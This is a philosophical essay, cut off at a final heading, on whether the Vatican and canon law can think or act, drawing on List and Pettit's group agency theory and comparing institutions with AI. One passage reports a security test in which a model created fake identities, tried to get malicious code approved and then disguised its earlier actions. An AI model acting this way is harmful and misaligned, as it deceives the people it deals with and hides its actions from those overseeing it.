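# Can institutions and legal codes think and act? The Vatican, canon law and the comparison with AI

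## What people mean when they say that the Vatican thinks

People often describe organisations in the words they use for minds. They say that a company wants a bigger share of the market, or that a court takes a dim view of a witness. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such sentences are literally true or only shorthand for statements about managers and judges. People now describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same words, and some writers look to institutions, which are older and more familiar, for help in deciding how seriously to take these descriptions.

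An example is Andrew Brown's *AI* (2023), an article that the journalist published in the Church Times, a British Anglican weekly, on 1 September 2023. Brown suggests that we can put the debates about AI into perspective by asking first whether the Vatican is alive. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People speak of the Vatican as something that acts and has an intellectual life. The remark that it "thinks in centuries" is perfectly sane, and useful for making sense of its behaviour.
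2. It is also obviously true that the Vatican has learned from experience. The "it" here is a bureaucracy, which consists of people and rules but is larger and more powerful than any of them. It learns through changes to its rules, though most of the time the rules are binding and hard to change.
3. Canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, is on its own only a written set of decision-making procedures, or what computer scientists call algorithms. No one supposes that it is alive. Where there is a living tradition, human beings do the living.
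4. By the same reasoning, nobody should regard computer code as alive, although the designers of current AI have built it so that we deal with it as if it were alive and even human.

Steps 1 and 2 are about an institution (a "hybrid" of humans and codes, in Brown's phrase), while steps 3 and 4 are about written code. The subject also changes from thinking and learning in the early steps to life in the later ones. Neither change is necessarily a mistake, but a reader who accepts every step may have agreed to less than it seems.

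The saying in step 1 is older than the article. The theologian Tracey Rowland, in Catholic World Report's *A Pope Who Thinks in Centuries*, recalls a scene from the 1963 film *The Cardinal*. A young monsignor argues that a little flexibility on policy could improve the social standing of American Catholics within a decade, and the old officials answer that the Church "thinks in centuries, not decades." This is hard to make sense of as a description of somebody's mental life, but it is clear as a prediction that these people will refuse a concession that helps within ten years if they think it will harm the Church in a hundred. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. Brown's first step amounts to saying that this stance works on the Vatican, which leaves open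 whether anything there really thinks.

### The Vatican and its law

"The Vatican" can refer to at least four things. Vatican City State is the small territory in Rome that the Holy See and Italy created in the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The state's own *Origins and Characteristics* describes it as an instrument of the Holy See's independence. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, and canon 361 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* applies the term to the Pope together with the Secretariat of State and the other bodies of the Roman Curia. The Curia is the administration of departments, tribunals and offices that assists the Pope. The Catholic Church is the whole community of baptised Catholics, who number over a billion according to CanonLaw.info's *Master Page on the Johanno-Pauline Code of 1983*.

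These differ in law as well as in size. Vatican City State's *Diplomatic relations* explains that the State and the Holy See have distinct international personalities, and the State has its own law, separate from canon law. The officials in the film were speaking of the Church. Brown's description of a bureaucracy of people and rules fits the Holy See best, so from here on "the Vatican" means the Holy See in the sense of canon 361, the Pope and the Curia together.

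The Vatican is a slightly awkward example of a thinking institution because so much depends on one man. The Pope holds supreme power in the Church, and canon 333 allows no appeal against his decrees, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that what "the Vatican" thinks is just what the Pope thinks. But when a pope dies, the institution runs for weeks without one. Under canon 335, nobody may alter anything in the governance of the universal Church during that time, and officials must follow special laws written for it.

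The Code of Canon Law is easier to define. Valdrini explains in *Roman Catholic Canon Law* that there are two Codes, one of 1983 for the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong, and one of 1990 for the Eastern Catholic Churches. Both consist of short articles called canons. "The Code" here means the Latin one, as amended. Before the 1917 Code, which it replaced, a lawyer with a hard case had to search medieval collections, the laws of the Council of Trent and volumes of papal bulls that were often incomplete.

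Parts of the Code do read like a program. For example, canon 352 sets out how to replace the dean, who presides over the cardinals. The cardinals who hold the titles of certain dioceses near Rome elect a new dean from their own number. The assistant dean presides at the election if he is present, and otherwise the oldest of them does. They then submit the name to the Pope for approval. Brown's use of the word "algorithm" is understandable, but nothing happens until cardinals gather to carry out the procedure.

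Brown gives no instance of the Vatican learning, but the recent revision of the Code's penal law (Book VI) is a good one. Pope Benedict XVI ordered a curial department to begin the revision in 2007. His successor, Francis (2021), describes the process in *Pascite Gregem Dei*. The department looked for flaws in the existing law, wrote a draft and sent it to bishops' conferences, other curial departments, religious superiors and faculties of canon law. Experts revised the draft in light of the replies, consultors reviewed it again, and the text reached the Pope in February 2020. It came into force in December 2021. Francis writes that some in the Church had failed to see that charity and punishment belong together, and that this way of thinking, "as we have learned from experience", risks leading to the toleration of immoral conduct.

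A second case looks even more like an experiment. In May 2019 Francis issued rules on reporting sexual abuse and investigating bishops, for a trial period of three years. Francis (2023) replaced them with a revised version, *Vos Estis Lux Mundi*, after considering comments from bishops' conferences and the Curia and evaluating the trial period. In both cases people collected evidence of how a rule had worked and then changed it, which is the mechanism Brown describes. The first change took about fourteen years and the second under four, so the Vatican can at least legislate faster than the saying suggests. It remains an open question who the "we" that learned from experience is.

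### The machines

The other code in Brown's comparison is that of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights. Given a text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the weights on a vast amount of text to predict the next token. They then adjust them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes this second stage as training the model to act in accordance with human preferences. As of 2026, developers also reward correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the input text changes.

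An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as to search the web or run a program. Other software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Such agents can go far beyond their instructions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about a security test of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had not yet released. The model looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

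Brown was writing three years earlier, in 2023. He says that language models learn which words are likely to follow which, and that they do not understand a question "at all". The first claim still fairly describes the first stage of training. The second was a common view, but it has since become harder to hold with confidence. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets the objection that a model is a mere "stochastic parrot" against Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that accurate internal representations of the world may help a system predict text well, so training for prediction could produce something that plays the role of belief. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models that held up under differently worded prompts. This is evidence of a kind of internal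 map. It falls well short of showing that a model understands a question as a person does, but the claim that models do not understand at all would now have to be argued for.

### Agents, beliefs and feelings

The word "agent" needs the most care. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives three conditions for being one. An agent has states that represent how things are, it has goals that represent how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment to pursue those goals, guided by those representations. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three.

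The Vatican arguably meets these conditions too. Canon 364 requires papal legates, the Pope's envoys, to report on the condition of local churches. In *Praedicate Evangelium*, the constitution that reorganised the Curia, Francis (2022) describes the Curia as able to "draw upon and process" what the Church has learned around the world. The Vatican has stated goals, such as those Francis gives for penal law: restoring justice, correcting the offender and repairing scandal. It acts by promulgating laws and making agreements with states. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies the same conditions to a robot arm controlled by a language model. The weights, the model's current internal activity and the camera image represent the scene, an instruction such as "move the bowl to the sink" supplies the goal, and the arm acts by picking up the bowl.

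Two other uses of the word "agent" can cause confusion. In law and economics, an agent is somebody who acts on behalf of a principal, as attorneys and company directors do (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). The Curia is an agent in that sense, since it acts in the Pope's name and by his authority, but this doesn't show whether it has goals of its own. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), computer scientists set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to one another. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, also sees a tension between the computing and philosophical uses. Calling a product an "AI agent" therefore doesn't show whether it meets List's conditions.

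Beliefs, goals and intentions are intentional states, meaning they are about something. If a department can have findings beyond those of its staff, the curial department's finding that the penal law had flaws is about that law. Similarly, if a language model has an internal record of where New York is, that record is about New York.

According to functionalism, an influential view, something is a belief because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist could count a ruling in the Vatican's files as a belief of the Vatican if officials consult it and act on it much as people act on their beliefs. The same goes for a chess program's stored assessment that its queen is in danger, provided that the assessment makes the program move the queen. List accordingly allows for agents with three kinds of "hardware": biological, electronic and social. *Transforming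 Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the loosest accounts of this sort, which count anything that affects its environment and is affected by it as an agent, may include too much, because an action has to differ from a mere event.

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a toothache. One can ask whether anything besides the people who work at the Vatican feels sorrow when the Vatican expresses it, and whether anything at all feels sorry when a chatbot prints an apology.

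### Five questions

Brown's question whether the Vatican is alive stands in for five:

- Does it act, in the sense of List's conditions?
- Does it think or learn?
- Does it feel anything?
- Is it alive?
- Can we hold it to account for what it does?

Acting requires a minimal kind of thinking but not learning. An agent has to represent its surroundings and use that representation to decide what to do. A chess computer with fixed settings does this when it chooses each move in order to win, but if it falls into a trap once, it will fall into the same trap again. Much the same is true of an office that applies its rule book competently but never revises it.

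The ability to learn does not prove the ability to feel. Software can learn to read chest X-rays from a large set of images paired with diagnoses, and hardly anyone thinks it feels bad when it gets one wrong. The revision of Book VI needed reports, drafts and meetings, but nothing in the account of how it happened suggests that the institution had feelings beyond those of the people involved. Even *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which treats machine feelings as a real possibility, accepts that a system might have intentional agency without consciousness. It defines intentional agency as the capacity to set and pursue goals via beliefs, desires and intentions.

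Whether anything that feels must also be alive is more contentious. List considers, as a remote hypothesis, that an electronic system might one day be conscious, and such a system would feel without being biologically alive. Others think that mind and life cannot be separated. Enactivists, whose position Fourie sets out, tie agency to the organisation of living things. On their view, an agent must maintain its own boundary, have norms that come from its own need to stay in existence, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. If they are right, the answer to the fourth question constrains the answer to the first, and Brown's move from "not alive" to a general deflation of AI has more support than he states. But enactivism is a substantial theory, and he does not argue for it. Being alive does not imply feeling, since an oak is alive and presumably feels nothing.

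Being alive also does not make something answerable for its conduct. Many animals are alive and act on goals, yet List denies that they can bear responsibility, because they cannot judge their choices as right or wrong. Fourie points out that newborn children have legal rights but cannot make contracts or answer for crimes as adults do. A company can sue and be sued although it is not alive, and jurists have long used the idea of a fictitious person to cover such cases. Pursuing a goal does not settle the question of responsibility either. Mythos 5 pursued one through several steps of deception, and it is still unclear who, if anyone, should answer for harm done in that way.

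Brown is surely right that no one thinks canon law is alive, but he has answered only the fourth question. The first question is whether the Vatican acts, and his own examples of it thinking and learning suggest that he would say yes.

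## The view that institutions are agents in their own right

Some philosophers think that the Vatican literally acts. On their view, the Holy See, a company or a court can be a group agent, an organised collective that meets the conditions for being an agent as a whole, not only through its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit are the best-known defenders of this view.

List and Pettit place themselves between two older traditions, which Townsend (2013) describes in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. In the first, that of Thomas Hobbes, a crowd becomes an agent when its members authorise someone to speak and act for all of them. Pettit calls this a "redundant realism" because we could describe such a group completely by talking about individuals. In the second, which Pettit traces to Hegel, some higher force animates the group and gives it a single centre of agency.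 Pettit rejects this as mysterious. List and Pettit therefore need group agents that consist only of organised people, but that we cannot fully describe by talking about the people one at a time. Accordingly, List holds in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups, but that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

### Corporate decision structures

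Peter French gave the view much of its modern form in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company can intend things because it has a "corporate internal decision structure" with two parts. One is an organisation chart, which fixes who holds which post, who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the company's and not just an employee's. Some of these rules concern procedure (the board must vote at a proper meeting), and some concern policy (the decision must fit the company's established aims).

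In French's example, three Gulf Oil executives must decide whether the company will join a uranium cartel. Suppose one votes yes to please the chairman and another because he expects a bonus. Neither motive is Gulf Oil's reason for joining. If the three voted in the prescribed way, on the basis of reports from their subordinates and in line with company policy, the same event can be correctly described both as three people voting and as Gulf Oil deciding to join the cartel for the sake of its business.

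Canon law contains many rules of this kind. Canon 1405 of the Vatican's Code, for example, forbids a judge to review an act that the Pope has confirmed "in forma specifica" (in specific form) unless the Pope has first given a mandate. Such confirmation makes a department's decree an act of the Pope, even though its wording and drafters may be the same, so the rule that gives confirmation this effect is a recognition rule in French's sense.

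It is less clear that French's structures establish that companies have intentions. Football also has rules for what counts as scoring, and those rules don't create a state of mind. French shows how we distinguish a company's acts from those of its staff. Showing that the company has real beliefs and goals takes a further argument, which List and Pettit supply.

### The indispensability argument

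People say that the Catholic Church is committed to certain values. As List notes, one might suspect that this is shorthand for the commitments of individual clergymen and other Catholics, just as "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for the intentions of its managers or shareholders. List's reply goes as follows:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
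2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, then we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a school of international relations models states the same way. Scholars have often modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List adds that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

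However, Brown claimed only that talk of the Vatican's thinking is useful, which is much weaker than claiming that it is indispensable. A critic could agree with Brown and add that a full account of every official would be better still. I think the best answer on List's behalf is that such an account could miss what continues when the officials change. The revision of the Code's penal law began under Benedict XVI and ended under Francis fourteen years later. An explanation based on each participant's motives would have to be extended whenever someone was replaced, and it would not show that the work would have gone on with other people in the same posts, if indeed it would have. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, makes this stability part of the definition of a group agent, which must be disposed to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". Whether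 a given project would have continued with different people is an empirical question, and usually a hard one to settle.

Premise 2 rests on the general view that we find out what exists by consulting our best scientific theories and seeing what they cannot do without. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain what they observe, so we have reason to think that both are real. List calls this kind of justification provisional, because it lapses if there are special reasons for doubt. For example, someone calculating the motion of waves may treat water as a continuous fluid, but we know from physics that water consists of molecules. Opponents of group agency therefore have to give special reasons for doubting it. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is just a fiction. Elsewhere Moen argues that List and Pettit do not fully appreciate what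 follows from strategic interaction between a group's members, and challenges the view that ascribing agency to groups helps us to predict and explain what they do.

The argument covers only some collectives. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on some public good. Pettit explains the exclusion with the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. Each of them intends to act with the others, but we can't tell from how the group is organised what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess. A church or a company has standing procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, so we often can answer the same kind of question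 about it. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, provided that we need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

### Three church judges

List and Pettit argue that a group's beliefs cannot always be a simple summary of its members' beliefs, such as whatever most of them think. A hypothetical case from canon law shows why.

A priest stands accused of an offence that could cost him the clerical state. Canon 1425 reserves such cases to a panel of three judges, and canon 1426 requires the panel to decide by majority vote. Under canon 1321 of the Vatican's *New Book VI of the Code of Canon Law* (2021), the judges may punish him only if he committed an external violation of the law and it is gravely imputable to him, through malice or culpability. The defence produces a medical report according to which he had lost the use of reason at the time. Leaving all other legal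 questions aside, the judges hold these views:

| Judge | Did he do it? | Was it gravely imputable? | Convict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. The Code presumes that a violation is imputable unless it appears otherwise, and B thinks the medical report rebuts that presumption. C finds the act unproved but does not believe the report, so C's second "yes" means that the priest would have had no excuse if he had done it. Yet most of the judges hold that he did it, most hold that it was gravely imputable, and most hold that the court must not convict him.

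The priest goes free if the panel votes on the outcome, but is convicted if it votes on the two questions and applies the law to the answers. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox, in civil courts. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he broke it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalises the problem as the "discursive dilemma" and argues that any group that avows purposes will run into it. Such a group cannot count on both following its members' views on every question and keeping its own views consistent.

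Under the Vatican's canons on the ordinary contentious trial, each judge on a church tribunal's panel brings a written conclusion with reasons in law and in fact. Canon 1728 extends these rules to penal trials as far as the nature of the case allows. The judges present their conclusions in turn and discuss them. A judge may withdraw from his original conclusion during the discussion, and if the panel cannot agree on a sentence, it may postpone the decision for up to a week. One judge, the relator, then writes the sentence. He selects the reasons from those the judges gave, unless a majority has already settled which to use, and each judge must approve the text. According to *The Principle of Collegiality in the Exercise of Judicial Power in the Church*, this way of judging helps the court discover the truth and protects the judges' freedom.

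The canons require a majority for the sentence but no separate votes on the act and on imputability, so B and C would presumably outvote A and absolve the priest. But under canon 1622, a party can challenge a sentence as null if it gives no reasons. If the panel chose its reasons by a majority vote on each question, it would find that the priest committed the act and that it was gravely imputable to him, yet absolve him in the same sentence.

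The relator could avoid this by writing only that the prosecution had failed to prove everything it needed to, which B and C could both sign. But the tribunal would then have no position on whether the priest did it, and people may need one. Canon 1348 allows the priest's superior to give warnings even after an acquittal, and a sensible warning would be different for a man who did something terrible while out of his mind than for a man who probably did nothing.

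Pettit's own remedy resembles the judges' discussion. The group votes on each question as it arises and checks the result against its earlier votes. When it finds an inconsistency, it discusses which votes to give up. Whatever it chooses, it will end up holding at least one view that a majority of its members rejected when they voted. For Pettit, this is the sense in which a group has to make up its own mind.

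### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad procedure and a cleverer one would do better. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that a whole class of procedures must fail. They consider rules that take in the judgments of all the members and give back the judgments of the group, and they set four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, so long as each member's own judgments are rational.
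- *Anonymity*: every member counts equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap all their views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- *Collective rationality*: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts what follows from its other judgments.

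No rule meets all four conditions if there are at least two members and the propositions include some *p* and *q*, their conjunction "*p* and *q*", and the negation of each.

The three judges are enough to prove the result for a panel of three. Let *p* be that the priest did it and *q* that it was (or would have been) gravely imputable. By anonymity and systematicity, the panel's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both *p* and *q*", so the panel must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all of them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all of them, it has to accept "not *p*", "not *q*" and "both *p* and *q*", which is also a contradiction. The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so raising or lowering the threshold makes no difference. The proof is shorter for two judges. If one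 accepts *p* and the other denies it, the panel has to accept either both *p* and its negation or neither.

A group that wants coherent views on such questions has to give up one of the other conditions. If it votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, it violates systematicity, because it ignores what its members think about the conclusion. It can also let one member's judgments settle everything. Such a dictatorship violates only anonymity, and it is relevant to the Vatican because the Vatican is headed by a pope.

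The theorem also helps to explain how a group's attitudes can depend entirely on its members without mirroring them. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience: the group's attitudes cannot differ unless something about its members differs. If a panel votes on the premises, and we know this rule and what every judge thinks about both questions, we know its verdict, with no extra group spirit involved. Knowing only what the judges think about the verdict isn't enough. In the example, one judge would convict and two would acquit, yet the panel convicts. If instead one judge answered yes to both questions and the other two answered no to both, one would still convict and two would acquit, but the panel would acquit. The group's view therefore supervenes on the whole pattern of the judges' views, including their views on the premises.

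This at least partly answers the charge of redundancy, but it does not show that the panel has a mind. The theorem concerns functions from sets of judgments to sets of judgments, and a spreadsheet could carry out the premise-based rule. The case for calling the panel an agent still depends on the conditions for agency and the indispensability argument.

Townsend also objects that the dilemma may be a problem only for something that is already an agent. A television station might ask three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two of them want the diving to replace one of the programmes, but two oppose dropping *Game of Thrones* and two oppose dropping *Mad Men*. This is awkward for the station, but no viewer is confused, because "the majority" is a different pair of people each time. The three judges could be seen in the same way.

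Pettit can reply that the judges have a job to do together. They cannot both convict the priest and release him, so each of them has a reason to want the panel's views to be consistent. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure for consistency without assuming a group agent in advance, since it requires only individuals who intend to do something together and know this about one another. He doubts the next step, in which the collective responds by adopting a better procedure, because that looks like something only an agent could do. This is not much of a problem for church tribunals, because a pope promulgated their procedure and the judges did not have to invent it. The puzzle is harder for the first people who organised themselves, though it seems possible that they agreed, as individuals, to follow a rule. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as a person depends partly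 on whether others recognise it as one.

### Interpretation and what lies behind it

Defenders of group agency disagree about what makes a group an agent. Dennett, as quoted by List, counts something as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Deborah Tollefsen defends a view of this kind for organisations in *Groups as Agents* (2015). On this approach, called interpretivism, the Holy See is a rational agent if we can reliably make sense of what it does by treating it as one, and there is no deeper fact to discover. We likewise treat other people as having beliefs without first inspecting their brains.

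List holds a more demanding realist view. For him, successful interpretation is good evidence of agency, but what makes something an agent is having representations and goals that guide its actions. The two views usually give the same answer, but they can disagree about something that behaves intelligently for the wrong reasons. For example, an embassy's clerks might answer every letter by copying out the matching page of an immense book. By luck, the answers might be sensible and consistent for decades, although nobody at the embassy ever reads a report or keeps a file. An interpretivist seems committed to calling the embassy an agent. A realist can deny that it is one because nothing inside it keeps track of how things are.

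We can often look inside an institution. A historian can find a papal envoy's report on a local church and check whether the officials who later made a decision about that church had read it and relied on it. This is an advantage of List's version, because it gives us a way to find out that we were wrong.

A common objection to the intentional stance is that it counts too many things as agents. On this view, a thermostat "believes" that the room is cold, "wants" it to be warmer and so turns on the heating. If that is enough for agency, calling the Vatican an agent means little. Moving from interpretivism to realism does not remove the objection, because a thermostat does have a part that varies with the temperature and a setting that it acts to reach.

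Dennett partly accepts the point. In *True Believers* (1981) he treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, but he also requires the intentional stance to be useful. We could predict a lectern's behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would not move. Taking the stance towards a thermostat is slightly more convenient than describing its wiring, and we depend on the stance for nearly all our predictions about people.

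Pettit sets a stricter standard, under which an agent must be able to pursue its goal in significantly different circumstances and adjust its behaviour to suit them. He therefore denies that a sunflower is an agent, although it reliably turns to follow the sun. His example of a very simple agent is a robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. It has to detect bottles and cups of different shapes in different positions, and move, grip and lift accordingly. A thermostat, by contrast, just leaves the heating on when a window is open. The Holy See's trial and revision of the rules on reporting abuse suggest that it adapts far better than a thermostat.

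### The Cuban missile crisis

Premise 1 of the indispensability argument is partly empirical, so it helps to consider a case where someone tried the alternatives. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after some days of extreme danger the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

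Allison's rational actor model treats each state as a single person who chooses the best means to its ends. It explains the main moves in the Cuban missile crisis quite well. By putting missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union could quickly narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons and protect an ally. Removing them made sense once the United States, which was far stronger in the Caribbean, had threatened to attack and promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles were withdrawn.

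The same model explains the details poorly. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews did little to hide the sites from the air until after the Americans had found them. They also built the sites in a layout that American analysts recognised from photographs of the Soviet Union. It is hard to see why a single rational agent would hide the shipments but not the sites. Allison's organisational model treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations, each with its own routines. This mostly resolves the puzzle, because different services handled the shipping and the construction, and the construction crews built the sites as they always had in the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide them. Allison's third model explains decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. It fits the choice of a blockade, which emerged from days of argument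 between advisers who wanted an air strike and others who feared one.

The difference had practical consequences. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Officers in Cuba had given the order without Moscow's permission, but anyone who thought of the Soviet Union as one person would naturally have taken the attack as a decision by Moscow to escalate.

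The evidence for List and Pettit's view is mixed. It supports treating a state as an agent when its leaders make a large decision and follow it closely, but counts against this when the outcome depends on how distant units carry the decision out. A defender can fairly reply that people also act from habit and against their own plans, and we still call them agents. But the defender then concedes that a state may be an agent in some matters and hardly one in others. On List's realist version, Soviet agency fell short because the aim of secrecy existed in Moscow but did not guide what the construction crews did.

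Allison's alternatives to treating the state as a single actor still rely on institutions. The organisational model replaces the state with several smaller organisations, and even in the bargaining model an official's aims depend heavily on the post he holds. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that states are always unified agents, but much less reason to think that we could explain the Cuban missile crisis without mentioning institutions.

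### The Pope and the Holy See

The Holy See is a hard case for this view because one man, the pope, can settle almost anything there, and Pettit himself has doubts about groups of that kind. He takes from Hobbes the model of a group whose members agree to follow a single authorised spokesperson. This person's words determine what the group thinks, rather than reporting it. Pettit says we might describe the result as an individual agent, a dictator who has gained power by getting others to pursue his desires according to his picture of the world. He sets the model aside because few groups work this way.

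The Holy See appears to be one of the few institutions that escape the impossibility theorem's dilemma by giving up anonymity, the condition that every member's judgment counts equally. Canon 331 of the Code of Canon Law gives the Pope supreme power by virtue of his office. He is the supreme judge of the Catholic world under canon 1442, and he can call any case to himself. Under canon 1404, no one may judge the First See, which is his own. Of all the ways out of the dilemma, this one gives us the least reason to believe in a group agent, since the institution's coherent views may just be one man's.

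Pettit allows for a spokesperson who rules at arm's length, leaving matters to standard routines and stepping in only when something goes wrong. The fact that the Pope can do little in person is therefore weak evidence that he does not rule.

The legal limits on a pope are weaker than they look. Canon 336 of the Vatican's Code also gives supreme and full power to the college of bishops, but only together with its head, the Pope, so the college cannot outvote him. Catholic doctrine also limits what he may teach. The First Vatican Council, which defined the Pope's primacy in 1870, held that popes receive divine help to guard the teaching of the apostles, not to publish new doctrine. No court can enforce this limit against a sitting pope, so it works only because popes and those around them accept it. Still, a pope who rejects a proposal because he believes his office does not permit it defers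 to something other than his own wishes, which a dictator in Pettit's simple model never has to do.

The courts provide better evidence. According to the Vatican's constitution on the Curia, the Roman Rota, the Holy See's main court of appeal, is a collegiate court whose judges the Pope selects. It often rules on whether a particular marriage was valid, and the Pope has probably never heard of the couple. When a panel rules, the Holy See has a position on a question on which the Pope has no opinion. We can't reduce this position to the Pope's beliefs, and because a panel can run into the discursive dilemma, we can't always reduce it to what most of the judges think on that question either.

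For the seventeen days between Francis's death on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV's election on 8 May, there was no one at the top whose beliefs and desires could be the Holy See's. John Paul II's 1996 law for such periods leaves ordinary business and urgent matters to the College of Cardinals. Most heads of departments lose their posts when a pope dies, but the Rota continues to hear cases. The cardinals meanwhile pursue a definite goal, the election of a new pope by a two-thirds majority, and have rules to follow if the voting drags on.

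A sceptic can reply that the cardinals are only carrying out a dead pope's instructions, and John Paul II's law does affirm a pope's right to decide how the Church will choose his successor. The institution also has less agency between popes, because canon 335 bans changes to the Church's governance. It can act on its existing aims but can do little to revise them. But the cardinals still have to count the ballots and respond to any emergency themselves. If the Holy See were just a ruler with a staff, it should stop being an agent when the ruler dies, and a new agent should come into existence when the cardinals elect his successor.

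The Holy See's promises are evidence against that description. Pettit holds that a group agent can commit itself through its authorised voice, and that groups probably need this ability to do the jobs we create them for. The Holy See made the Lateran Treaty under Pius XI. Later popes did not have to make it again, and Italy has dealt with all of them as representatives of the same party. Legal continuity alone does not prove agency, but officials under successive popes have also known what the Holy See undertook and acted on it.

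The answer therefore depends on which of the Holy See's actions we want to explain. Studying the pope himself is the best way to predict whom he will make a cardinal next year, and for that purpose little would be lost by calling the Holy See his staff. But the institution's records and established aims are a much better guide than his personality to whether the Holy See will keep a treaty he did not sign, or how the Rota will treat a certain kind of marriage case. The saying that the Vatican thinks in centuries fits this second kind of prediction, since no pope has reigned for even fifty years.

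## The view that only people think and act

Individualists hold that only people think and act. On their view, a true sentence about what the Holy See wants or does is true because of what certain people want and do. Most individualists still use such sentences, but some read them as shorthand for statements about people, and others as metaphors or useful fictions. The position can also have a moral motive. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that respect for individuals requires us to accept that only they act and answer for their actions.

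### Intentions with "we" in them

People acting together seem to do more than the sum of what each set out to do, and an individualist has to explain this without a group mind. John Searle made the best-known attempt in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). He imagines people scattered around a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each would run there whatever the others did. He then imagines dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Each dancer runs because the troupe is performing the piece and this is her part in it. Searle argues that we cannot build her intention out of "I intend to run" and beliefs about what the others intend. He calls her intention a we-intention.

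Searle argues that a we-intention can exist entirely in one person's head, so no group has to be doing the intending. If a dancer hallucinated the rest of the troupe, she would still intend that *we* perform the ballet, though she would be wrong about who was there.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello to explain how people came to have this ability. When chimpanzees hunt monkeys they coordinate their positions, but each seems to want the monkey for himself, and the strongest usually gets most of it. Early humans had to hunt together or starve. They learned to pursue a goal with a partner and to understand that either of them could fill each role in the hunt. About 150,000 years ago, when groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone, people began to follow conventions that they expected any member of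 their culture to know. Spiegel argues that this account requires only individuals who "synchronise" their intentions. They must all at least want to belong to the group, and the rest of what the group does follows from rules for combining what its members want.

List and Pettit could accept nearly all of this, since they never claimed that every joint activity creates a group agent. Institutions whose staff share very few intentions are harder cases for an individualist. An archivist at the Vatican might file an envoy's report only for the salary, and the report might still affect what the Holy See does years later. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle answers that institutions depend on acceptance. Paper of a certain sort is money, and a man elected in a certain way is pope, because people accept that they have certain powers. The archivist only has to go along with this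 arrangement and doesn't need to share anyone's aims.

### Rewriting the sentences

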